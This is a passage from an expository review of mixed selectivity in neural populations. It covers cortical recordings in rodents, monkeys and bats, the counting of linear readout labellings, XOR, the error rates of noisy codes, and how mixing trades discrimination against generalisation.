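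The connection is easier to see in the ReLU integration networks. Each new boundary at which a neuron switches on adds a dimension to the population's activity, so if that activity spans only four dimensions, the neurons can have only four different response shapes.

A type is not necessarily pure, though. With two totals, the four pure neurons max(±Y₁, 0) and max(±Y₂, 0) span four dimensions, but so do two pairs of mixed neurons in which the members of each pair have opposite directions. Keeping the dimensionality low would limit the network to a few types but not align them with the variables. Aligning them would require some additional pressure, such as an energy penalty on the network's code.

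### Separate groups for separate contexts

In a context-dependent task, the correct response to a stimulus depends on a cue. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, found that networks trained on such tasks developed specialised groups of neurons without anatomical constraints, but only when the input was low-dimensional. The newer version, *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026), extends the finding to complex behaviour more generally. It also describes implicit modules, in which the activity for different purposes lies along perpendicular directions. A neuron can take part in several implicit modules, so they relate to explicit modules, the specialised groups, much as a rotated code relates to a pure one.

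The input's dimensionality probably matters because a high-dimensional input already separates the combinations of stimulus and context, so a network can produce the correct responses with little further processing. With a low-dimensional input, the hidden layer has to separate them, and it can do this simply with neurons that one context switches off. Similarly, the XOR networks in the previous section stopped building combinations once a third input made the answer easy enough to read.

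In Jarvis and colleagues' context task, no neuron was specific to one context. This may not conflict with the results above, because the task used a separate input for every item. That makes the input high-dimensional, and Johnston and Fusi would not expect specialised groups there. The two studies also trained different networks on different tasks, so a direct comparison would require training one network on one task while varying the dimensionality of the input.

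Neurons in a context group are not pure in the sense used here, because their activity depends on both the context and the stimulus. These groups specialize by context, whereas each neuron in a pure code responds to a single variable.

### Categories or random mixtures in the cortex

Neuroscientists disagree about whether cortical neurons fall into categories. Both sides usually plot neurons as points in selectivity space, where separate clusters indicate categories and one continuous cloud indicates random mixing.

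Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) made the influential case for random mixing in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*. They recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats judging the rate of a series of clicks, flashes or both. Neurons responded to the rat's choice and the type of stimulus in seemingly arbitrary proportions. To test whether the mixing was random, the researchers measured the angles between neurons' tuning directions and found that neighbouring directions were about as close together as in a random population.

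*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion for the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value. Rats made decisions that depended on both a difficult perceptual judgement and the size of the rewards. Clustering the neurons without a model of the task produced distinct groups, and each group's response profile matched one decision variable, such as confidence. Neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper brain structure, mostly encoded one variable, the overall value of the decision. This is strong evidence for categories because the groups matched both a behavioural model and the neurons' connections.

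Neurons can form clusters without being pure. Kaufman and colleagues describe another study of rat orbitofrontal cortex, in which the animals weighed the probability and size of rewards. The neurons again formed clear clusters, but the researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster. Each cluster may still prefer one variable, since a decoder can use weak responses.

The largest recordings so far favour mixing over separate types in most of the cortex. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, analysed public recordings of more than 14,000 units in 43 cortical regions of mice making visual decisions. They found clearly separate groups of neurons in only a few regions, mainly primary sensory areas. Activity was also higher-dimensional in areas further from the senses, which fits Langdon and Engel's result that few dimensions go with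 few types.

Work on the mouse visual system shows a similar loss of categories between the eye and the cortex. *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* arranged 1,149 retinal output cells by how similarly they responded, and found clusters that corresponded to known cell types. *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* applied the same method to the primary visual cortex and found that neurons spread smoothly over the whole range of responses.

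According to Kaufman and colleagues, tests for clusters quickly lose statistical power as the number of variables grows, so failing to find categories is weak evidence against them unless the researchers also show that their test could have detected them. Random-looking mixtures can also be an artefact of leaving a relevant variable out of the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron encoded only one object. When they analysed the neurons using the positions of only two objects, the neurons for the third appeared to mix those two.

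The task may also determine whether neurons are pure or mixed. If an animal gets a reward whenever its choice matches the stimulus, only four of the eight combinations of stimulus, choice and reward can occur. Under the missing-corner condition, neurons should mix these variables if the four combinations are equally common, even in a brain that would otherwise keep them separate. Many laboratory tasks, including the one behind the large mouse dataset, have this structure. But the condition doesn't imply that the mixtures are random, so it could explain why few neurons are pure but not why neurons don't form groups.

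## What nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout compute

A linear readout can produce many more responses from nonlinear mixed neurons than from pure or linear mixed ones. This is the main benefit that neuroscientists claim for mixed neurons, and it has a short geometric proof. It is harder to establish whether animals use this capacity, or whether a network benefits from it when its training gave it no reason to mix.

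### Weights for exclusive-or

Suppose a readout must be active when exactly one of the light and the tone is on, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of a and b.

No weights let the readout compute XOR from neurons 1, 2 and 3, whose activities are a, b and a + b. Each neuron's activities for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as its activities for "light only" and "tone only", so the same is true of any weighted sum of the three. XOR needs the weighted sum to be above the threshold for "light only" and "tone only" and below it for "neither" and "both". The sums for "light only" and "tone only" would then have the larger total, but the two totals must be equal.

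Adding neuron 4, whose activity is ab, solves the problem. With weights of 1 on neuron 1, 1 on neuron 2 and −2 on neuron 4, the sum is

a + b − 2ab

This sum is 0 for "neither", 1 for "light only", 1 for "tone only" and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for "both", so a threshold of ½ gives the right answer in all four cases. Neurons 3 and 4 alone also suffice, with weights of 1 and −2. But these two neurons respond identically to "light only" and "tone only", so no readout of them alone could tell whether the light is on.

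The extra neuron can be any neuron with a non-zero interaction c₃ in the regression equation, not just one that computes ab, if it has a weight of −2/c₃ and the weights on a and b are adjusted to match. For example, the ReLU neuron max(a − b, 0) works with a weight of 2, along with weights of −1 on neuron 1 and 1 on neuron 2. A neuron with an interaction of 0.1 needs a weight of −20, which magnifies its noise twentyfold.

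### Counting what a readout can do

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four conditions "active" or "inactive". A linear readout of neurons 1 and 2 can produce 14 of these labellings. Of these 14, two give every condition the same label, eight give one condition a different label from the other three, and four depend only on the light or only on the tone. The readout cannot produce the other two, XOR and its opposite.

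Thomas Cover, an information theorist, published a general formula for this count in 1965. If P conditions are points in a space of D dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear readout can produce is

N(P, D) = 2 [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, D)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For four conditions in a plane, this gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. One more dimension adds C(3, 3) = 1 inside the brackets, and the count rises to all 16.

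The formula comes from adding the points one at a time. Each labelling of the first P points extends to at least one labelling of P + 1 points, because the new point must fall on one side of the boundary or the other. It extends to two exactly when the boundary could pass through the new point without changing the other labels. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one of its degrees of freedom, so N(P, D − 1) labellings extend to two. Therefore N(P + 1, D) = N(P, D) + N(P, D − 1), which for the fourth point in a plane is 8 + 6 = 14.

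Cover's formula assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as three on a line or four in a plane. Combinations of three or more binary variables violate this assumption because the four corners of each face of a cube lie in a plane. The true count is then lower than the formula gives. The table gives both counts for pure neurons.

| Binary variables | Conditions | Possible labellings | Cover's formula | Labellings a readout can produce | Share |
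|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 128 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 3,882 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 412,736 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

Without nonlinear mixing, a linear readout of two binary variables can compute every labelling except XOR and its negation. With three variables, it can't compute most labellings, which is why Tye and colleagues argue that nonlinear mixing matters more as tasks become more complex.

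Linear mixing changes none of these numbers. If every neuron's activity is a weighted sum of V variables, then any linear readout of those neurons is also a weighted sum of those variables, and the conditions stay within V dimensions even with a million neurons.

A simple readout needs P − 1 dimensions to produce every labelling of P conditions. Three binary variables give eight conditions and so require seven dimensions. The pure neurons a, b and c could provide these together with the nonlinear mixed neurons ab, ac, bc and abc. The neurons have to differ, since a thousand copies of ab add only one dimension. Fusi and colleagues therefore list diversity as a requirement alongside nonlinear mixing.

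The gap is just as large for variables with many values. Two variables with k values each give k² conditions, but pure neurons span at most 2(k − 1) dimensions, however irregularly each neuron responds to its own variable. With eight values each, pure neurons span at most 14 of 63 possible dimensions.

### The monkey experiment

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this extra dimensionality in recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects one after the other and had to remember them and their order. In one task, it then saw a second sequence and reported whether the two matched. In the other, it had to pick out the two objects from an array by looking at them in the right order. With four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second and two tasks, there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

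They first tested whether a population can encode a variable when no single neuron prefers any of its values. They altered each neuron's responses so that its average activity was the same in both tasks, but its responses to particular combinations of task and objects could still differ. A decoder could still recover the task from the population. When they equalized average activity across objects instead, a decoder could still recover the objects.

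This is possible because neurons can jointly carry information that doesn't show up in their individual averages. An XOR neuron, which is active for "light only" and "tone only", has no preference for the light, since it is active in half of the conditions with the light on and half of those with it off. Together with neuron 2, it still reveals the light. If the tone is off, an active XOR neuron means that the light is on, and if the tone is on, it means that the light is off. But a single linear readout cannot use this information without making errors, because if every neuron has the same average activity with the light on as with it off, so does any weighted sum of them. The decoding result therefore shows that information is spread over the mixed neurons, while the case for simple readouts depends on the dimensionality.

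The 24 conditions can be divided into two classes in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality by counting how many of these labellings a linear classifier could reproduce, since that number grows exponentially with the dimensionality. They could check a labelling by training the classifier on some trials and testing it on others. Separate test trials matter because noise pushes the points off any plane and makes the activity look higher-dimensional than it is. Fusi and colleagues explain that a boundary that exploits this noise fails on new trials.

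Pure neurons could span at most seven dimensions here, one for the task and three for each object. By Cover's formula, a readout of such neurons could produce at most 781,312 labellings of the 24 conditions, less than 5% of the total. The recorded activity instead reached the maximum dimensionality that 24 conditions allow. However, the estimated dimensionality grows with the number of neurons, and Rigotti and colleagues enlarged the population by relabelling the objects in the recorded responses. This assumes that the unrecorded neurons mix objects in much the same way as the recorded ones.

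The dimensionality fell on trials where the monkey went on to make a mistake, and the fall came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' mixed responses. The identities of both objects could still be decoded with high accuracy on these trials, so the neurons apparently still held the objects in memory, but in a form from which a simple readout could compute fewer functions.

This is the study's strongest evidence that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour, but it is a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, could weaken the nonlinear responses and separately cause the mistake.

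### Later recordings

A more direct test uses a task whose solution is an XOR. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were black or white. After a delay of about a second, the two arms appeared, one black and one white, and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it had seen. The correct turn, left or right, is the XOR of the first colour and the arrangement of the arms. Seventeen mice averaged 90.5% correct after two to four months of training.

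Among nearly 10,000 neurons in the visual, retrosplenial and posterior parietal cortex, the researchers found cells that were active mostly for one of the four combinations of colour and arrangement, much like neuron 4. They measured each cell's nonlinearity on a scale from 0 (a weighted sum) to 1. Cells that mixed the remembered colour with the current view averaged 0.56, compared with 0.20 when they shuffled the trial labels. Mice that ran through the same maze without learning the task did not develop the same code, so random wiring alone is unlikely to explain it.

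On error trials, retrosplenial cells carried significantly less information about the correct direction. Poorer memory of the first colour could explain some of the drop, since the memory signal in retrosplenial activity was also weaker before mistakes. But when Kira and colleagues compared correct and error trials with similar memory signals, the difference remained over a range of signal strengths. A signal for the chosen turn could also be mistaken for XOR information, because the chosen and correct directions are the same on every correct trial. However, cells that responded only to the choice tended to become active after the mouse's running had already begun to diverge.

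These results agree well with those from the monkeys. Dang and colleagues, whose monkeys judged whether two squares appeared in the same place, found much less nonlinear mixed selectivity. Nonlinear mixed neurons were about twice as common in the prefrontal as in the parietal cortex, and remained more common (8.6% against 6.6%) in samples with equal overall selectivity. The strength of the interaction, measured by the F-ratio of the ANOVA, also rose during a session as the monkeys' performance improved, from 0.99 to 1.15 in the prefrontal cortex and from 0.96 to 1.02 in the parietal cortex.

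The F-ratio barely changed when the monkeys made mistakes. In the prefrontal cortex it averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials, and in the parietal cortex 0.96 and 0.94. Dang and colleagues conclude that nonlinear mixing has a somewhat limited role, but they caution that there were few mixed neurons and few error trials. ANOVA gives an F-ratio near 1 when there is no interaction, so there was very little nonlinear mixing on correct trials that could have been lost on error trials.

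The choice of variables may also have contributed. The analysis tested whether a neuron's preference for locations depended on whether the square came first or second, but the monkey's decision depended on the combination of the remembered and current locations. The analysis left out trials on which these two locations differed, because the second square then always appeared in the same place. It could therefore have missed a neuron that signalled a mismatch.

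Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements, while two macaques performed three tasks in each session. Part of the activity encoded the task and the stimulus position separately, and part encoded an interaction between them, which is a sign of nonlinear mixing. However, the memory task always came last in the session, so slow changes in the recordings or the animals' motivation could have added to the apparent differences between tasks.

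High dimensionality may also be only a stage in the computation. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Prefrontal neurons first represented the numbers together with details such as their order. The decision then appeared in a low-dimensional part of the activity that did not depend on which numbers the monkey saw. A same-or-different judgement needs nonlinear mixing somewhere, but one dimension can hold the answer once the network has computed it.

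### Does the brain use the extra dimensions?

Fusi and colleagues argue that a brain built from highly specialised neurons could learn only a small number of simple tasks. They also mention that the dimensionality of frontal activity falls on error trials in rodents. In another result they mention, a moderate dose of amphetamine separated the high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity more clearly, while higher doses reversed the effect.

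When a task depends on one variable, they consider a code for just that variable best, because extra dimensions make it harder to learn a good boundary from few examples. For tasks that depend on several variables, they predict that the areas with the highest dimensionality drive behaviour.

Kira and colleagues' results in mice do not fit this prediction neatly. Silencing the posterior parietal cortex impaired performance about as severely as silencing the visual or retrosplenial cortex, yet the parietal cortex had the fewest mixed neurons. A low density of mixed neurons does not prove low dimensionality, and the parietal cortex may be needed for something else, such as controlling movement. But an area can evidently be essential to an XOR task without having a high density of neurons that mix the two cues.

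Tye and colleagues are less convinced that a task requires high dimensionality. A network trained on one complex task may need only a few particular nonlinear mixed neurons. One neuron that computes ab is enough for XOR, even if the animal is tracking ten other variables. In their view, high dimensionality is useful mainly when a population's future task is unknown or when an animal has to switch between many tasks. A new task then requires changing only the readout weights.

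The number of neurons also limits how much a circuit can mix. Twenty binary variables have about a million combinations, and reaching the maximal dimensionality would take about as many neurons. If the variables are split evenly between two tasks, and the network never has to combine variables across tasks, 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables a circuit mixes at a given moment.

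High dimensionality alone is weak evidence that an animal uses it. A classifier that an experimenter trains on labelled trials can work even if no neuron in the brain has its weights. High dimensionality can also arise by accident, since random connections followed by a threshold produce it. Error trials are better evidence because they link dimensionality to behaviour, but their results conflict between studies. A convincing test would reduce the nonlinear mixing while leaving the information about each variable intact, and then check whether the animal fails only on tasks that combine variables. Amphetamine is not selective enough for this test because it affects much else.

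### Does unrewarded mixing bring the benefit?

Artificial networks that mix without an incentive allow a clearer answer, because the experimenter knows every weight. Some of this mixing does not help a simple readout. In the autoencoder that puts two features on one neuron by chance, the hidden neurons have no activation function, so the mixing is linear and adds no dimensions.

In the ReLU networks that Fanthomme and Monasson trained to keep running totals, by contrast, a neuron with tuning direction u has activity max(u · Y, 0), which is not linear in the totals Y. A linear readout can therefore report whether two totals have the same sign, which is XOR again, using four neurons with tuning directions (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the totals are 3 and −1, the activities are 2, 0, 4 and 0, and the weighted sum is −2. In general, the sum is twice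 the smaller of the two totals' absolute values, positive if the totals have the same sign and negative if they do not.

A linear readout of pure neurons can't tell whether Y₁ and Y₂ have the same sign, whatever the weights or activation function. A weighted sum of pure neurons is always some function of Y₁ plus some function of Y₂, so the sums for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to the same total as those for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no threshold can separate the two pairs. Training rewarded neither pure nor mixed neurons, but a simple readout can compare the signs only from the mixed ones.

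Fanthomme and Monasson reused a sigmoidal network that they had trained to keep three totals. They froze all its weights and attached one new output unit, with one trainable weight per neuron. The task follows an experiment in which monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of moving dots, depending on a cue. If the third total was negative, the output had to be 1 when the first total was positive and 0 when it was negative. If the third total was positive, the same rule applied to the second total. They report that the new weights were easy to learn, and they plot the output, but they give no accuracy figure or comparison with pure neurons.

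A comparison would be informative because the rule contains an XOR. When the first two totals have opposite signs, the correct answer depends on which of them is positive and on the sign of the third. Whatever the sizes of the three totals, a readout of pure neurons must get at least one of the eight combinations of signs wrong. If all eight are equally likely, its accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%, while reading the first total alone gives 75% accuracy.

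Mixed ReLU neurons can do better. Let A be the second total minus the first, and let B be c times the third, where c is a positive constant. The expression

Y₁ + Y₂ + ½(|A + B| − |A − B|)

equals 2Y₁ when the third total is negative and 2Y₂ when it is positive, provided that B is at least as large as A in size. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU neurons with opposite tuning directions, and Y₁ + Y₂ needs one more pair, so six neurons are enough. Mistakes are possible only when the third total is close to zero, and a larger c narrows that region.

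The activation function determines how much a linear readout can compute from mixed neurons. The next table counts the labellings of the eight sign combinations that the readout could produce, assuming totals of fixed sizes and no noise.

| Neurons | Dimensions | Labellings out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure, with any activation function | 3 | 104 |
| Linear mixed | 3 | 104 |
| Mixed sigmoidal, half active at zero current | 4 | 146 |
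| Mixed ReLU, switching on at zero current | 6 | 254 |
| Mixed sigmoidal, with a shifted threshold | 7 | 256 |

The two labellings that mixed ReLU neurons cannot produce are three-way XOR, which depends on whether the number of negative totals is odd or even, and its opposite. For any ReLU neuron that switches on at zero, the activity for Y minus the activity for −Y is u · Y, so a readout's sums for opposite points always differ by a linear function of Y. Adding neurons with other tuning directions doesn't change this.

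A sigmoidal neuron that is half active at zero current has a stricter limit. Its activities for Y and −Y always add up to 1, so neither the same-sign task nor the context rule is possible, however thoroughly the neurons mix. Fanthomme and Monasson's sigmoidal neurons reached half activity at a current of 0.1, which removes this restriction. They had chosen the offset to prevent training from getting stuck when all the weights started at zero. Reusing their network therefore depended on both the threshold and the mixing, neither of which was there to serve the new task.

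The missing comparison would be easy to run. Networks in which each signal has its own input and output neurons keep their totals about as well as the others, but their neurons are pure. If one of these networks were frozen and the same kind of output unit were trained on the context rule, it should reach an accuracy of at most about 87.5%. The amount by which the mixed network clearly exceeded that accuracy would measure what unrewarded mixing had made available to the output unit.

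## Reliability when neurons are noisy

Counting labellings leaves out noise. Real neurons respond a little differently on every trial, and a decoder makes a mistake when noise moves one condition's activity pattern closer to another's. Mistakes are rarer when the patterns are further apart, but any code can spread them out by using more activity, so a fair comparison must hold activity fixed. Jeffrey Johnston, Stephanie Palmer and David Freedman made this comparison in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* and found that decoders make far fewer errors with neurons that respond to specific combinations of values than with pure neurons.

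### The order of a code

Suppose stimuli have K features with n possible values each, which makes n^K stimuli. In a code of **order** O, each neuron responds to one combination of values of O features and is otherwise silent. The population has one neuron for every such combination. A code of order 1 is pure, and a code of order K, the fully mixed code, has a separate neuron for every stimulus.

For the light and the tone, K and n are both 2. The pure code has neurons for "light on", "light off", "tone on" and "tone off", and each condition activates two of them. The fully mixed code also has four neurons, one per condition, and each condition activates only its own. The neuron for "light on and tone on" computes ab.

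There are C(K, O) ways to choose O of the K features, and each choice has n^O combinations of values, so the code needs C(K, O) × n^O neurons. Each stimulus activates one neuron for each choice of features. If an active neuron has an activity of 1, the total squared activity is C(K, O).

The most similar stimuli differ in only one feature. Changing that feature affects only the C(K − 1, O − 1) choices that include it. For each of these, one neuron switches off and another switches on, which adds 2 to the squared distance. Dividing the squared distance by the squared activity gives

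2C(K − 1, O − 1) / C(K, O) = 2O/K

If we scale every code to the same total squared activity P, the squared distance between the most similar stimuli is 2PO/K, which grows in proportion to the order O and reaches 2P for the fully mixed code. No code with non-negative activity can exceed 2P, because the squared distance between two patterns is 2P minus twice their dot product, and the dot product cannot be negative.

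For three features with four values each, the three possible codes are:

| Order | Neurons | Active neurons per stimulus | Squared distance | Squared distance when P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 48 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 (fully mixed) | 64 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The fully mixed code has three times the squared distance of the pure code but uses about five times as many neurons. These values agree with the general expressions that Johnston and colleagues derive.

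The factor of three also depends on how we measure activity. If we use the variance of each neuron's activity instead of its squared activity, the factor falls to about 2.3, because pure neurons are active more often and the variance leaves out their average activity. Johnston and colleagues used the variance in their simulations because it slightly favours the pure code.

### From distance to error rate

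With independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each neuron and the best possible decoder, the error rate is approximately

N × Q(SNR × √(O/2K))

Here SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio √(P/σ²), and Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. N is the number of stimuli at the minimum distance, which is K(n − 1) for orders below K and n^K − 1 for the fully mixed code, where all stimuli are equally far apart.

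With three features of four values each, N is 9 for the pure and order-2 codes and 63 for the fully mixed code. Noise can therefore cause a mistake in more ways in the fully mixed code, but each is so much less likely that the larger N hardly matters. At an SNR of 9, the formula gives one error in about 930 trials for the pure code, one in 1.1 million for the order-2 code and one in 160 million for the fully mixed code.

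Johnston and colleagues simulated three features with five values and five features with three values, using 5,000 to 10,000 trials per setting. Higher-order codes made fewer errors at every SNR, except where all the codes were at chance or made no errors. The formula matched the simulations closely at high SNR. Simulations of this size can't measure an error rate of one in a million, so the paper's largest differences, of several orders of magnitude, depend on the formula.

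Mixing can help even if the decoder needs only one feature. For the light and the tone at an SNR of 4, the formula gives an error rate of 2.3% for decoding the light alone with the pure code and about 0.5% with the mixed code.

### When neurons are scarce

High-order codes need many neurons. With six features of ten values each, the pure code needs 60, order 2 needs 1,500, order 3 needs 20,000, and the fully mixed code needs a million neurons. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has roughly 100,000 neurons, enough for order 3 but not order 4. Even so, order 3 triples the pure code's squared distance.

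Neurons also use energy when they are silent. To account for this, Johnston and colleagues assign one unit of a fixed energy total E to each neuron and leave the rest for activity. The squared distance is then proportional to O × (E − number of neurons). In the example with three features of four values, the pure code is best if E is below 84, order 2 is best between 84 and 96, and the fully mixed code is best above 96. With ten values per feature, the two thresholds rise to 570 and 2,400. Some mixed code beats the pure one whenever E exceeds n²K².

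The model therefore predicts that neurons mix fewer features when each feature needs finer resolution. Johnston and colleagues note that neurons in the primary visual cortex seem to combine fewer features than those in the prefrontal cortex, which often deal with coarse categories. But experimenters rarely record both areas in the same task, so the comparison is weak support.

### Other costs and other noise

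The paper's abstract describes the codes as using the same number of spikes, but its main analysis fixes the squared activity. Johnston's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Reliable and Context-Dependent Computation in the Brain*, which includes the paper's supplement, repeats the comparison with the sum of activities fixed instead. The fully mixed code still wins, by more than before, but with many features some low-order mixed codes do worse than the pure code, because they activate many neurons at once and must spread the same number of spikes among them. For squared distance, the order-2 code beats the pure code with up to four features, ties with it at five and loses from six onwards.

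The ranking of the codes barely changed in simulations with Poisson noise, in which the variance of a neuron's activity equals its mean. When silent neurons also fired spontaneously, mixed codes still tended to be the most reliable. However, the fully mixed code did worse relative to the other mixed codes because it has the most silent neurons, and a spontaneous spike from any of them is evidence for a wrong stimulus.

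Noise in the input is a different problem. If the input sometimes shifts a feature to a neighbouring value, codes of all orders are affected equally. If the input comes from pure neurons that sometimes switch on or off at random, the fully mixed code does worse. When the input neuron for one feature's value drops out, no combination is complete, so the whole population goes silent and the decoder has to guess every feature. In a code of lower order, neurons that don't depend on the missing feature still encode the others. In simulations with both kinds of noise, the fully mixed code's error fell faster as the SNR rose but levelled off at a higher value.

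### When large errors matter more than frequent ones

The error rate counts all mistakes equally, which makes sense for categories, but for a quantity such as an angle, a small error is better than a large one. In the fully mixed code, all wrong stimuli are equally likely, so a mistake usually gets every feature wrong, whereas a mistake in the pure code usually affects only one. With three features of ten values each, the average squared error of a mistake is about 2.7 times as large in the fully mixed code. When Johnston and colleagues measured mean squared error, the pure code and the order-2 code had lower error than the fully mixed code at low total energy, but at high energy the fully mixed code had lower error than the pure code.

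Wider response fields can reduce this problem. If each neuron responds to a range of neighbouring values, similar stimuli activate some of the same neurons, so the decoder tends to confuse a stimulus with its neighbours. This made errors more frequent but smaller. *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) describes the same trade-off. Response-field codes correct errors less well than random codes but quickly catch up when small decoding errors are acceptable.

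In the thesis, higher orders of mixing also had a lower mean squared error for three continuous features. Widening the response fields increased the error for these features, the opposite of the result for discrete values. Johnston does not explain the difference.

Continuous features show more clearly how the best code depends on the number of neurons and the time available. Finkelstein, Ulanovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal dynamic coding by mixed-dimensionality neurons in the head-direction system of bats*, compared pure cells, tuned to either the horizontal or the vertical angle of the head, with conjunctive cells tuned to both. Both populations had the same number of cells and fired the same number of spikes on average. With many cells and plenty of time, the pure population's error was √2 times that of the conjunctive population, because each conjunctive spike carries information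 about both angles. For D dimensions, the factor is √D.

Pure cells do better than conjunctive cells in small populations. A pure cell responds along a whole stripe of the space of angles, while a conjunctive cell responds only in a small patch, so a few conjunctive cells leave gaps. With five dimensions, pure cells could be better in populations of up to about 4,000 cells. Conjunctive cells had an advantage of more than √2 when the decoder had little time, because a pure code needs enough spikes from both groups of cells and one group may fire too few.

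The recordings fit this prediction. In crawling bats, 16.5% of cells were tuned to both angles when the head was turning quickly, four times as many as when it was turning slowly. The theory is less settled, because *Optimal Multivariate Tuning with Neuron-Level and Population-Level Energy Constraints* (2019) finds the opposite dependence on time, with the best tuning spread more evenly over both dimensions when the decoder has more time. The paper suggests that the conflict may come from a different estimator or other differences between the models.

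### Do recorded neurons mix for reliability?

If mixing makes codes reliable, neurons should mix features even when no task requires a response to the combination. Johnston and colleagues tested this with existing recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements. Monkeys had to remember the category of a moving pattern and, during the delay, sometimes make an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of the 61 neurons analysed, 40 responded to the category or the eye movement separately, 31 responded to particular combinations of the two, and some did both.

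Johnston and colleagues conclude that the brain may mix features to improve reliability. The recordings rule out the possibility that these neurons mix features only because the task requires the combination. But random connections also produce mixed neurons, whether or not mixing is useful, and the study did not test whether the monkeys made fewer mistakes when mixing was stronger.

### What broadly tuned neurons share

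The neurons in these codes are very specific, whereas most mixed neurons in trained networks respond at least somewhat in many conditions. Broad tuning does not by itself remove the benefit, because rotating the fully mixed code preserves every distance between responses, even though each neuron may then respond to almost every stimulus. However, the rotated neurons need negative activity, or a baseline that uses part of the budget. Johnston and colleagues also think a brain circuit would have more difficulty producing such a code.

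Other forms of broad mixing are harmful. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (Orhan and Ma, 2014) studied neurons whose response to two stimuli is a weighted average of their responses to each alone, as is common in the visual cortex. Half of the neurons weighted stimulus 1 by w and stimulus 2 by 1 − w, and the other half did the reverse. Moving w from 1 towards ½ left the total activity unchanged but reduced accuracy, for some pairs of stimuli by several orders of magnitude.

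A version with only two linear neurons shows why. With independent noise, the variance of each estimate is ½[1 + 1/(2w − 1)²] times its value without mixing, which is 1.9 times at w = 0.8 and 13 times at w = 0.6. At w = ½ the neurons are identical, and no decoder can separate the stimuli. Varying the weights from neuron to neuron recovered part of the lost accuracy. Orhan and Ma also showed that for two neurons with independent noise and a fixed total sensitivity, the best tuning directions are perpendicular and equally strong. Rotating both directions together does not change the accuracy, so a mixed pair can be as accurate as a pure one.

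The ReLU neurons in Fanthomme and Monasson's integration networks have evenly spread tuning directions and fall between these cases. The table compares populations with the same total squared activity, P = 1, when each of K running totals is either 1 or −1. It gives the squared distance between two states that differ in the sign of one total.

| Totals | Pure ReLU neurons | Evenly spread ReLU neurons | One neuron per combination of signs |
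|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 2 |

The middle column is 2 − (2/π)[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ], where θ is the angle between the two lists of totals and cos θ = 1 − 2/K. The squared distance for evenly spread neurons is 36% larger than for pure neurons when there are two totals, and 56% larger when there are four. The ratio to the squared distance for pure neurons never exceeds 2 for evenly spread neurons, but it is K for conjunctive neurons.

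Even this gain disappears if the network has to estimate small changes in the totals. If no total is close to zero, a small change moves the activity of both ReLU populations by the same distance, so with weak, independent noise their estimates are equally precise.

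## Generalising to new combinations of conditions

Spreading conditions over many dimensions lets a readout give each one its own response, but makes it harder to generalise to conditions outside the readout's training data. Training determines the weights only along the directions in which the training conditions differ, so it doesn't prepare the readout for a new condition that differs from them in some other direction.

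Researchers use "generalisation" to mean either responding in the same way to a noisy repeat of a known condition or responding correctly to a combination of variables that was missing from training. A code that is good at the first can be useless at the second.

### Noisy repeats and the fraction of active neurons

In *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off* (2013), Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi modelled neurons that combine two sources of information, such as a stimulus and a context, through random connections. A threshold sets the fraction of input combinations to which each neuron responds. The researchers varied this fraction and measured how well a linear readout could classify noisy versions of the combinations.

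The table shows why the fraction matters. The two sources are random patterns of on/off inputs of equal length. The entries are correlations between the activity patterns of a large population with Gaussian weights.

| Fraction active | Two combinations that share one source | A combination and a copy with 10% of its inputs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.37 |

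A readout needs the first correlation to be low, so that it can tell similar combinations apart, and the second to be high, so that noise does not change its output. Lowering the fraction of active neurons reduces both, but going from 50% to 10% reduces the second only slightly. At 1%, a population of 1,000 neurons has only about ten active for each combination, and only about four of these stay active when a tenth of the inputs flip. Barak and colleagues found that the best fraction depends on the task but was close to 10% in all the realistic cases they analysed.

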